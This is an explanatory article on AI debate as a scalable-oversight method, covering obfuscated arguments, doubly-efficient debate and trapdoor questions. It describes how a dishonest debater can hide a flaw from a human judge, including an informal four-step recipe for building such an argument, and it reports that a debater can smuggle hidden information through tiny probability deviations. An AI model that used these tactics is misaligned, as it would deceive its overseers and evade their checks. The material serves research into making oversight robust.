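Debaters are often unsure of an answer, so they need to be able to state probabilities. Suppose the honest debater correctly estimates that a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the correct answer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, so training debaters to win would teach them to be overconfident.

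Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best average score by reporting their true probability. One such rule scores debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Over 100 claims like this one, the overconfident debater scores about 0.02 points more than an honest debater on each of the 98 true claims, or 2 points in total, but about 5.3 points less on each of the 2 false ones, and so finishes more than 8 points behind.

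This requires a judge who can tell very similar probabilities apart. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest argument trees, each with around 30 questions, and the largest disagreement at any leaf was about 100% versus 96%. The judge would often need to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably an unreasonable requirement.

Separate probabilities can also hide a contradiction. Suppose the dishonest case needs both A and B to be true. The honest debater knows that they can't both be true but not which one is false, so they give each a 50% chance. These numbers don't rule out both being true. The solution was to make each answer conditional on the dishonest debater's earlier answers. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50% chance and that B has no chance if A is true.

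The debate about B now has to assume A, even if A is the false claim. A dishonest debater who collects enough false assumptions this way can defend almost anything. The team ended this line of work after finding physics arguments that used this tactic and had flaws the honest debater could not find.

### Judging one fragment at a time

Under these rules, a judge sees only a small part of an argument. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge such fragments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with quotes, in some versions by using them to back subclaims. A second expert chose quotes to rebut each step. Each judge saw one step without the others and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

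Ought collected 2,722 judgements and analysed 49 argument trees, with at least four judges for every step. Without evidence, judges performed at chance level. For each version, Ought chose the pass mark and the way of combining judgements that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. The table shows the results with those choices.

| What supported the claim | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
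|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims with quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The evidence helped, but Ought could not show that subclaims did better than quotes alone. The results also depended heavily on settings chosen after the data were collected. With another reasonable setting, accuracy for the trees with subclaims fell from 69% to 59%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, so the best setting for these trees relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step. Judges were too inconsistent to reliably distinguish 100% from 96%.

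In the less favourable setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer had emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. None of them showed that the politics caused this excitement, and the reviewer was in fact pleased about the film's artistic take on history. The second expert could rebut only with quotes, and so could not point out the gap. Barnes and Christiano's extra question about what the claims imply would have let a debater explain the gap.

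Other errors came from lost context. One false claim described a film's activists as high-school students, and the supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats". The full review showed that they were immature adults, but the evidence was spread across the text and didn't fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

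## What is an obfuscated argument, and why can an honest debater not answer it?

The rules from the physics debates help a debater who knows where the opponent has gone wrong. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a kind of dishonest argument that gets past all of these rules because neither debater knows where the mistake is.

### A false argument and a true one that looks the same

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a conclusion that both debaters know is wrong. A few faulty steps make it invalid, but neither debater knows where they are, and there are so many steps that a simple search is unlikely to find one. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If one step in 1,000 is faulty, the honest debater can accurately call each step 99.9% likely to be right, but this gives the judge no reason to reject the step on which the debate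 ends.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that playing a debate well might take an infeasible amount of computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating in ordinary language can often make arguments that put an opponent in this position, and that these arguments are hard to tell apart from a certain kind of honest argument.

Those honest arguments are long and fragile. Both debaters know that the conclusion is right, but so many steps have to hold that a few mistakes would ruin the argument, and it is too large to search. The dishonest debater can then claim that there is a mistake in it somewhere without saying where. The judge sees almost the same thing in both cases:

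| | Obfuscated argument for a false answer | Fragile argument for a true answer |
|---|---|---|
| The debater making the argument | Says a flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument | Says the same |
| The opponent | Says there is probably a flaw but can't locate it | Says the same |
| A step that the judge checks | Almost always right | Always right |

Only the last row differs, and noticing the difference takes many checks. If one step in 1,000 is faulty, a judge who checks steps at random needs about 700 checks for a 50% chance of finding it.

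If the judge knew that the opponent could find a flaw, the opponent's failure to name one would settle the matter. Barnes and Christiano therefore limit the problem to cases where the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent could find one. The opponent may be unable to, or the honest debater may not know whether the opponent can. The honest debater may also know that the opponent can, but from long experience with similar arguments, which is hard to convey in a debate.

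### Calling a composite number prime

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice falsely claims that it is prime.

Bob knows she is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. One such test uses the fact that dividing 2<sup>p−1</sup> by an odd prime p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but this result doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run tests like this on a 617-digit number in well under a second.

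Alice supports her claim that RSA-2048 is prime by choosing a number X and making two subclaims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none from X up to its square root. Together these would prove her claim, because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. RSA-2048 has exactly one prime factor in that range, so exactly one subclaim is false. She picks X so that both seem equally likely to be true.

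Bob can only reply that one of the two subclaims must be wrong. If he could always tell which, he could factor RSA-2048, since each correct choice would halve the range and about 1,000 choices would leave only the factor. Alice doesn't know which subclaim is false either, but she only has to name one new number in each round, while Bob would have to do a calculation that nobody has managed. She has replaced an easy question, whether the number is prime, with hard questions about where its factors lie.

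Even a two-level debate fails in this way. In the version in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Alice splits the range of smaller numbers into many intervals at once and claims that each one contains no prime factor. At most two of these claims are false, and Bob has to check the intervals one by one to find the false ones.

The example only works if factoring is hard, which nobody has proved, though it still looks hard. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast method. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, explained that Anthropic's forthcoming result was a quantum algorithm for problems about lattices, not factoring, and that he had no specific information about any imminent danger to current encryption. The largest recent success was a 270-digit number, which an Anthropic engineer factored with Claude's help in September. Eisele (2026), in *Can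 AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that this took ten days and the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 30 years. It involved no new algorithm, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). A large enough quantum computer could factor RSA-2048 quickly, but nobody has built one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this argument to defeat a real debate. Alice can reply with the same complaint, that the proof behind Bob's primality test contains a mistake she can't find. But Bob's proof is fairly short, and he may be able to convince the judge that finding a mistake in it would be much easier than factoring a huge number. Alice's failure to find one would then count against her. A judge could also learn to ban arguments like hers. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about arguments where the judge can't see such a difference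 in difficulty, and noted that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

### Spreading one error over many leaves

Factoring is a special case, but Barnes and Christiano give a construction in formal logic that works for any false claim F. It uses other statements A, B and C, each of which, as far as the debaters know, has a 50% chance of being true. In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.

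Alice starts with two subclaims:

- **Claim 1:** A.
- **Claim 2:** If A, then F.

Together they imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. If A is true, it is claim 2, and if A is false, it is claim 1. She then splits each of them again:

- **Claim 1.1:** If B, then A.
- **Claim 1.2:** If claim 1.1 is true, then A.
- **Claim 2.1:** If C, then claim 2.
- **Claim 2.2:** If claim 2.1 is true, then claim 2.

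Suppose A is true. Claims 1.1 and 1.2 both end in A, so both are true. Claim 2 is false, and C determines which of its subclaims is false. If C is true, claim 2.1 is false because it leads from something true to something false, and claim 2.2 is true because it starts from something false. If C is false, claim 2.1 is true because it starts from something false, and claim 2.2 is false. When A is false, claims 2.1 and 2.2 are both true, and B determines in the same way whether claim 1.1 or claim 1.2 is false.

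| Case | The one false leaf | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | Claim 2.1 | 25% |
| A true, C false | Claim 2.2 | 25% |
| A false, B true | Claim 1.1 | 25% |
| A false, B false | Claim 1.2 | 25% |

Alice can keep splitting, and each new level doubles the number of leaves, but still only one is false. After 10 levels there are 1,024 leaves, each 99.9% likely to be true, and after 20 levels there are more than a million. She never has to write out the whole tree, because a debate follows one path and she needs only one new statement per round. Bob can't object to any of the splits, because each pair of subclaims implies the claim above it.

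The construction does leave out one thing that a real debate needs. "If B, then A" is no easier for a judge to settle than A was, so Alice also has to move towards claims that a person can check. Barnes and Christiano's informal method for doing this has four steps:

1. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure it has enough substance that, if it is false and you may assume it anyway, it helps you defend your answer.
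3. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.

With any figure other than 50%, Bob would have a hint about where to look. If he disputes the subclaim, Alice repeats the process to defend it. If he disputes the step from the subclaim to her answer, the rule on dependent answers lets her assume the subclaim. After many rounds, she is either defending something true or relying on many false assumptions.

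Faults in a program can be similarly hard to find even when nobody planned to hide them. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer would struggle to say where they are, and the programmer most likely would too.

### The physics trees

Barnes and Christiano believed that obfuscated arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied. They drew trees for three of those questions, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each question in a tree has an honest answer and a dishonest one, and the dishonest answers at one level are supposed to imply the dishonest answer above. A tree has a flaw wherever that implication fails or a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. They saw no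 easy way to find the flaw without checking every question, and at the early branches it was unclear which half contained it. A reader noticed that in one tree the honest debater had doubted every part equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

They compared these with their two honest trees, each less than half filled in. With around 30 questions per tree, even the largest disagreement at any leaf, about 100% against 96%, can decide the whole argument. If 30 independent claims must all be true, the chance that they are depends heavily on how sure the judge is of each one:

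| Confidence in each claim | Chance that all 30 are true |
|---|---|
| 96% | 29% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A judge who can't tell 96% from 99.9% therefore can't tell whether to believe the conclusion.

An honest tree can also have weak spots. The honest tree for a puzzle about three icebergs had more than 20 questions before any branch reached a leaf. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of those questions, because the writer hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes could support the answer. Fixing this would have meant rebuilding that part of the tree around all the forces on the iceberg (gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air). In practice, an honest argument may therefore fail some checks, which removes even the small difference in the last row of the first table.

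Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs of a dishonest tree. One possible sign was a difference between the argument and the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. But an honest expert's argument can differ in this way too, because experts often reach an answer using shortcuts and intuition and then have to build a longer argument for the judge. Another possible sign was that the argument is long and needs every part to be true, but this can also be the case for honest arguments.

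The evidence for this is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that people can produce such arguments. They had come up with a number of arguments, "eyeballed them" and judged that someone with practice could get good at producing them, but they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. They also saw the tactic in free-form debates, where it was less clear how much it helped because a dishonest debater had so many other ways to cause confusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further, writing that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and that some training set-ups may therefore be likely to drift towards it. The trees are a good reason to take that possibility seriously, but they come from a few people working on a few puzzles, and nobody counted how often the tactic succeeded.

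### What limited debaters can settle

The results for PSPACE and NEXP depend on debaters having unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that learned shortcuts would let real models find the right path through an argument far too long to write out, but they gave up this hope because of obfuscated arguments. They concluded that if debaters can do only polynomial computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which have a proof short enough to check.

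If Bob has to guess where a flaw is, his failure to find one is good evidence for the argument only if random choices would probably have found a flaw. This holds when the argument is small compared with the number of checks, or when it can be wrong only by having many flaws. But Alice could write out an argument that small in full, and a checker could go through it. Following a single path was supposed to make it possible to check much larger trees, but it no longer does so reliably when the debaters are limited.

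A reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate and then quote from each other's. The team agreed that this would work and was close to how they would run debates in practice. But this approach only covers arguments short enough to write down, so it doesn't get beyond MA.

The limit matters because people often know more than they can prove to an outsider. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they could support with an argument that a layperson can check step by step. For instance, an experienced programmer may be fairly sure that a design will fail under heavy use because similar designs have failed before. AI models may be in the same position if they have learned concepts that give them the answer quickly but don't help them find the error in an argument that uses different concepts. Sometimes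 a model could find such an error if there were one, but can't convince the judge that it could.

### The same problem in amplification

Amplification has no opponent who benefits from a bad split, but it can still produce a bad split. When a reader asked how the problem applied to amplification, the team replied that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. A tree that uses a good split and gives the right answer may then look like one that uses a bad split and gives a wrong answer, and it isn't always possible to tell them apart without unpacking the whole tree.

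Suppose a human splits the question of whether RSA-2048 is prime into 1,000 questions about whether a particular interval contains a prime factor. A model that answers "no" every time is right about at least 998 of them, so training it to be accurate on each question would reward those answers. But together the answers imply that RSA-2048 is prime, which is false. The human could have asked for a primality test instead, but would need to know that a better way to split the question existed.

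A bad split can therefore make both debate and amplification fail. Unlike amplification, debate has an opponent who may know that the combined answer is wrong, but this doesn't help the judge unless the opponent can show which part is wrong.

### How common is the problem?

In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes described two broad kinds of hope for dealing with obfuscated arguments. One is that they rarely come up in practice, and the other is that a protocol can detect when a debate is vulnerable to them.

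Obfuscated arguments might be rare because they are hard to build. Barnes thought it plausible that her own method would fail for many claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed to a more specific difficulty: Alice must spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors but may be difficult in most subjects. For example, someone who lies about the meaning of a foreign sentence may soon have to contradict themselves.

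The reply was that weaker versions are probably common. If someone asks for the best option, Alice can offer the best one she has found, even if she suspects that more work would turn up a better one. Bob can beat her if he gets more time, so a supervisor can check whether the answer changes when one side has more resources. Factoring is worse because a little extra time doesn't help Bob until he finds a factor. Someone would have to show that gaps this wide occur only in problems with extra structure that a protocol can use. One proposal along these lines would let Bob test Alice on a similar problem that he has built so that he knows the answer.

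Obfuscated arguments would also matter less if honest debaters could usually find an argument that holds even when a few of its steps are wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it. If Alice names 66 supporting papers and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing an error by checking one at random. If she names only 50, she may be wrong about just one of them, which would lower his chance to one in 50.

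Sturdiness helps less in a deep tree, where a one in four chance at each of ten levels multiplies to about one in a million. In 2025, Barnes made the related point that an argument's sturdiness and size trade off against each other. In her view, what matters is how quickly exploring the tree produces evidence about which debater is dishonest.

She also thought that the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she didn't think this would always be possible. She gave a counterexample from Christiano, a model that learns to translate without seeing any translations. It may know what a sentence means from patterns across a huge amount of text, and there may be no short and sturdy argument for that knowledge. In 2020, she and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified with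 small or sturdy arguments.

Another response is to reject fragile arguments. Prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates probabilities instead of looking for the flaw, does this because it can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. Li et al. and Brown-Cohen et al. both regard fragile arguments as suspicious anyway when each step relies on imprecise human judgement. Barnes wrote in 2025 that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but honest debaters whose only arguments are fragile will then lose.

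The other kind of approach that might work is to recognise when a debate is open to obfuscation. Barnes's test is whether the debate follows the structure of the debaters' understanding, so that they could easily tell which branch contained any flaw. A debate about where the factors of RSA-2048 lie fails this test, whereas one about why a primality test works passes it, because debaters who know the mathematics can quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right. A protocol that could apply the test would make it possible to trust some long and fragile arguments, but it still wouldn't help with knowledge that a model has but can't support with any argument people understand.

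One commenter proposed something similar in 2020, suggesting that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but feared that the reasons for suspicion would be hard to defend. Barnes told Filan that in a mechanics problem, she might find an argument about forces "a bit fishy" because arguments about energy are usually simpler. But in quantum physics, she would have no idea which strategies were reasonable, and judges who know little about a debate's subject are in the same position.

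Debate handles knowledge that comes from experience badly, such as an expert's sense, after solving many problems, that one approach is cleaner. A debater could claim that a rule of thumb worked on both halves of the training data and invite the opponent to dispute either half. But neither debater would remember how well the rule worked on each example, so the opponent wouldn't know which half to dispute. Barnes and Christiano were by then exploring other methods for knowledge that comes from patterns in data.

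Irving replied to Barnes in 2025 and agreed with her account of the two hopes. He said that scalable oversight experiments since the original debate paper had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He and his colleagues hoped to run more experiments with people and to build datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted such experiments to test whether a method gets the right answer very reliably, since a method can beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin and still fail often.

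## Can debaters avoid the problem by writing the whole argument out?

An obfuscated argument works because most of it is never written out. The debate follows one path through a huge tree of claims, so Alice supplies only the claims on that path, and nobody examines the faulty claim. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out what changes if Alice has to write out the whole argument first.

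### One full record, one disputed step

Their model treats a task as a program written in ordinary language. Some of its instructions are mechanical, such as adding two numbers. Others ask a question that only human judgement can settle, such as whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous. If the program takes T steps, its full record has T entries, one for the result of each step. The debate is short:

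1. Alice writes out the full record. Where the program asks for human judgement, she writes the answer she predicts a person would give.
2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that entry and the earlier entries it depends on. If it follows from them, Alice wins. If not, Bob wins.

The judge takes the earlier entries as Alice wrote them. Suppose she writes that a function returns 7 when it really returns 6, and a later step doubles the result to 14. Only the 7 is an error, because 14 is double what she wrote. If every entry in a record follows from the ones before it, the record is correct, so a record that ends in a false answer must contain an entry that doesn't follow. Bob finds it by running the program himself and looking for the first entry where his record differs from hers. If Alice's record is correct, naming an entry won't help him.

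"Doubly efficient" means that the work is feasible for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation. The judge's time may grow only in proportion to the length of the material, and the number of human judgements should ideally not grow at all. The 2018 theorem about PSPACE did not limit the honest debater's computation.

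Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the protocol meets this standard for any problem that such a program can solve in polynomial time. The honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, enough to run the program once while keeping track of the current position in the record. When T is a million steps, the logarithm multiplies the time by about 20. The judge needs time proportional to l log T, where l is the length of one question to a person, and asks at most one such question however large T is.

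This requires a judge who can jump straight to one place in a long document. The paper also has a version, based on the halving method, for a judge who reads everything the debaters say. That judge's time grows with the program's memory use, but the number of human judgements needed is still constant.

The paper's motivating example is contract drafting. A misplaced comma in a contract or law can cost millions, so a company training an AI to draft contracts would want feedback on every passage, but it can't pay lawyers to read every draft in full. With this protocol, a lawyer would read only the few sentences in dispute. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the case of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official. He wrote laws that gave him great power through a few key phrases, and the legislators who passed them didn't notice. The hope is that a second drafter of equal skill,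 rewarded for finding such phrases, would have pointed to one.

People answer questions only during training. Once the system is in use, the two models still debate, but no human takes part, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob reports a flaw.

### Why obfuscation fails against a full record

To hide an error, Alice needs claims that neither debater can evaluate. A full record contains none, because each entry is either a mechanical step or a question that a person can answer, and under the model's assumptions both debaters can predict that answer accurately.

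If Alice has to write out all 59,049 leaves of the tree, Bob no longer has to guess which branches lead to the false one. He can read the leaves before he says anything, find the false one and win the first debate. The judge still settles only one leaf. His win is consistent with the limit Li and colleagues proved on what a checker can learn from a few queries, because Bob now predicts the judge's answer for up to 59,049 leaves.

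Alice can't use the factoring trick either, because nobody can judge at a glance whether a 617-digit number has a prime factor in some range. She would have to write out roughly 10<sup>308</sup> divisions.

The protocol also covers problems where Alice has to come up with a solution. She writes down her solution and any supporting argument, and the debate is about the record of a program that checks them. The work required stays about the same, not counting the work of finding the solution. This extends the protocol to problems in NP and, with the version for uncertain answers described below, in MA. Doubly-efficient debate therefore stays within the limit that Barnes and Christiano had identified, but reaching it takes the human much less work because they no longer have to read the whole argument.

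Writing the whole argument out doesn't let the debaters skip any part of the problem. Alice has to produce every part and Bob has to check it, just as amplification needs a correct answer to every part. But with Bob as an opponent, a person has to confirm only one part. A single AI can't reduce the person's work this way in general when human judgement is a black box, though *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives proofs with one AI for computations that tolerate some wrong answers.

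### When people give different answers

Many questions of judgement have no single answer that everyone would give. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and gives an AI this plan:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks.
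3. Combine the results using a standard statistical model.
4. Measure why the studies differ from one another.

Qualified people disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so the theory treats the answer as a random draw, as if someone picked a person at random and asked. This gives Alice a new way to cheat. Suppose she dislikes the results of 20 studies, and for each one 40% of people would see a clear flaw. She can write "flawed" 20 times, and no single entry looks unreasonable. But the chance that 20 people picked at random, one per study, would all say so is about 1 in 90 million. This is the problem with chance that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018.

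The solution is to make Alice commit to probabilities and to stop her from choosing the outcomes. For each step of the record:

1. Alice states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the entry is "yes". Otherwise, it is "no".
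4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it to dispute Alice's probability.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks many people the disputed question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her probability; otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry of the record determines the winner.

Suppose Alice says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a study. The debaters contribute 0.62 and 0.91, which add up to 1.53, and they drop the whole part to get 0.53. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed and the review leaves it out. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is truly random, so an honest debater can guarantee a fair draw whatever the other does. To keep the numbers secret, each debater gets the other's number from a separate copy that can't see the debate. If Bob thinks far fewer than 75% of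 people would see a flaw, he stops the debate and raters decide.

### How sensitive the conclusion may be

Alice's probabilities will never be exactly right, and small errors can add up over a long record. In a computation with T steps, errors of around 1/T in each probability can change the final result substantially. The theorem therefore applies only to programs that tolerate small errors, and a number K measures this tolerance.

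In the definition, M is the program, x is its input, O gives each possible question z its true probability of a yes, and O′ gives slightly different probabilities. The program is K-Lipschitz if, for every O′ and every x,

|P(M says yes using O) − P(M says yes using O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question z)

If changing every probability in the caffeine review by up to one percentage point could change the chance of concluding "caffeine helps" by almost three points, K would be about 3. K should be small for a review that pools many studies with a clear overall effect, but it may be much larger when the result is on the edge of statistical significance, because including or excluding a few studies could reverse the result.

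Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast computing the average answer to a survey with computing whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. Small errors have little effect on the average. If each of 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly, the expected average moves by at most 0.1 percentage points. But the same errors would make the odd-or-even result wrong about 43% of the time. The researchers argue that a computation this sensitive to errors is barely meaningful anyway, because real data about human opinion always contains small errors.

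The costs of the three versions are as follows, each up to a constant factor:

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, for a program with memory S | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Full record, definite answers | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Full record, uncertain answers | K<sup>2</sup> T log T | K<sup>2</sup> + l log T | K<sup>2</sup> |

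With definite answers, the honest debater always wins. With uncertain answers, the program only has to be right more than two-thirds of the time, and the honest debater wins at least 60% of debates. Holding about 130 debates and taking the majority result would raise that to 99%.

The number of human judgements grows with K<sup>2</sup> because halving the error in a poll takes four times as many people. The method saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T, the number of steps in the record. Otherwise, the poll on one step would need as many answers as there are steps.

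With the paper's constants, even a small K requires a very large poll. If K is 1, Alice's probability has to be within about 0.17 percentage points of the poll result, and the formula for the poll's size gives roughly 20 million answers about a single step. The proof has to cover the worst case, and a practical version could use a smaller poll at greater risk. "Constant" here means only that the size of the poll doesn't grow with the length of the record.

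Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the proof of this theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. The formal version, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, uses an outside source of randomness instead of the two debaters' numbers, and its constants differ from those in the paper. The paper advises readers to trust the formal version if in doubt.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can use the tolerance for small errors to pass on hidden information and still win. In the caffeine review, Alice could make all her probabilities 0.05 percentage points too high to signal one thing, or too low to signal another. Each deviation is too small for Bob to win by disputing it, and together they barely affect the verdict, but the amount of information they reveal can grow in proportion to the number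 of steps. Holland and colleagues propose checking a moving window of recent steps for errors that keep pointing the same way. This gives the judge more work and limits only this method of signalling. The theorem on doubly-efficient debate still holds, but it covers only the correctness of the verdict, not what else a debater might do with the record.

### The record may be too long to write

All the amounts of work above depend on T, the number of steps in the reasoning when it is written in a form that people can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation, because the AI must be able to write out reasoning that careful people could have checked in full. An AI that has learned good shortcuts may reach the answer in far fewer steps, none of which a person could judge.

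*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that any AI reasoning should have a version that humans can judge. It relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, the widely held view that a standard computer can imitate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, so the human version should be only polynomially longer. But a polynomial increase can still be enormous. If n steps of AI reasoning became n<sup>100</sup> human steps, ten steps would become 10<sup>100</sup>. The post suggests that the human version of a learned shortcut might be as long as all the data the model was trained on.

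The thesis also implies only that a longer version exists, not that the AI could produce it. The model in Christiano's translation example might not be able to.

To study the gap, the post adds a second oracle, D, which stands for what the AI debaters have learned. Both D and the human-judgement oracle, H, can now answer yes, no or "don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't. When D answers yes or no, a program can expand the answer into steps that H can judge, and a function gives the number of steps for a question of a given length.

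Suppose the AI's own record has t steps, and each step uses an answer from D that expands into t human steps. The full human-readable record then has t<sup>2</sup> steps. In a recursive debate, Alice expands only the answer that Bob disputes, so she writes 2t steps. With k levels of increasingly capable oracles, each explained using the level below, she writes about k × t steps instead of t<sup>k</sup>. For five levels of 1,000 steps each, that is 5,000 steps instead of 10<sup>15</sup>.

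But the protocol fails even with only two levels, because D can't answer every question. Alice can fill her short record with questions to which D's honest answer is "don't know" and give each a definite answer. If exactly one answer is false, neither debater knows which. Bob would have to work through the long version of each answer in turn, which brings the total back to t<sup>2</sup>. Alice's claims about which intervals contain a prime factor are answers of this kind.

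Writing everything out therefore works only because both debaters can judge every entry. If an entry stands for work that nobody has done, the record can again contain a flaw that neither debater can find. For this reason, Li and colleagues describe doubly-efficient debate as a solution for a more limited class of problems.

### Testing the opponent with a planted answer

Even if Bob can't say which answer is false, he might be able to show that Alice had no way of knowing any of them. The post proposes letting him test her on a similar question that he has constructed so that he knows the answer. In the factoring case, he can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, where the factors of the product lie. If Alice could locate factors, the copy would pass.

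The post calls these trapdoor questions. Bob must be able to create one together with secret information that lets him answer it, even though D can't answer it. Alice must also be unable to tell his question from those that normally come up in the debate, since otherwise she could admit ignorance only when she recognises a test.

After Alice writes her record, the recursive protocol lets Bob either dispute one of her answers, as before, or put a trapdoor question to a fresh copy of her. If the copy doesn't answer, Bob may make his question the subject of the next round, where his secret information gives him the advantage. If the copy does answer, he has to dispute something in Alice's record. This poses little risk to an honest Alice, provided the trapdoor question is no harder than the questions she has already answered.

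A reader questioned that proviso in the comments, asking what would stop Alice from just saying "I don't know". The reply was that one would have to prove that the two questions are about equally hard, so that repeated failure on similar questions counts as evidence against her original answers. The researchers didn't know how to define similarity so that this would work.

Some questions also can't have planted answers. The post's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input into a string of fixed length in such a way that nobody knows how to find an input for a chosen output except by trying one after another. Let h be a hash function that takes two strings, x and w, of n bits each and returns n bits:

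- **No planted answer:** Given x, find a w for which h(x, w) equals a fixed target, such as all zeros. Some cryptocurrencies use puzzles of this kind to make users prove that they have done a lot of computation.
- **Planted answer possible:** Given x and y, find a w for which h(x, w) equals y.

In the version with a fixed target, Bob can easily pose a question, since any x will do. But to know the answer, he has to find a suitable w himself, which is as hard for him as for Alice. If n is 256, he should expect to need about 10<sup>77</sup> attempts.

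In the other version, he picks x and w at random, computes y = h(x, w), and gives Alice only x and y. She faces the same hopeless search for w, which he already knows. She also can't tell that he computed y from w, because without w, x and y look like two random strings.

The difference seems to be that Bob can choose the target to fit his answer. He can plant answers in some other well-known hard problems in the same way. For example, he can hide a group of mutual friends in a random social network by adding the missing friendships between them. For most problems, though, it is unclear how Bob should choose questions that look like the ones that come up naturally.

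The post discusses one general way for Bob to produce a question whose answer he knows. He picks any possible answer and checks whether it works for a given question. If it does, he asks that question, and if it doesn't, he asks the opposite question, for which it does work. This method requires each kind of question to come up about as often as its opposite.

Unfortunately, the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. A computer can quickly determine whether two towns are connected by a route of at most k roads. But determining whether they are connected by a route of more than k roads that never visits the same town twice is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and no efficient method is known. An honest Alice who can answer questions about short routes would then lose because she couldn't answer questions about long ones.

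The researchers concluded that trapdoor questions can't fix recursive debate in general, and that it was unclear which problems trapdoor questions would work for. They thought questions in real training might have some helpful regularity, and asked readers for more counterexamples, especially problems that split naturally into hard parts with no way to plant an answer. They also said they had found a different protocol with better properties. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues released the first version of prover-estimator debate, which keeps the recursion but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw.

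## How does prover-estimator debate work, and why does a dishonest prover gain nothing?

Prover-estimator debate, like recursive debate, follows one path down a tree of claims. Alice, the prover, splits each claim into subclaims and picks which one to follow, which was Bob's job in recursive debate. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice earns points by showing that his probabilities are wrong in a particular direction. If neither of them knows where the flaw is, Bob can express that uncertainty in his probabilities, and Alice earns no points because she can't show which direction they are wrong in.

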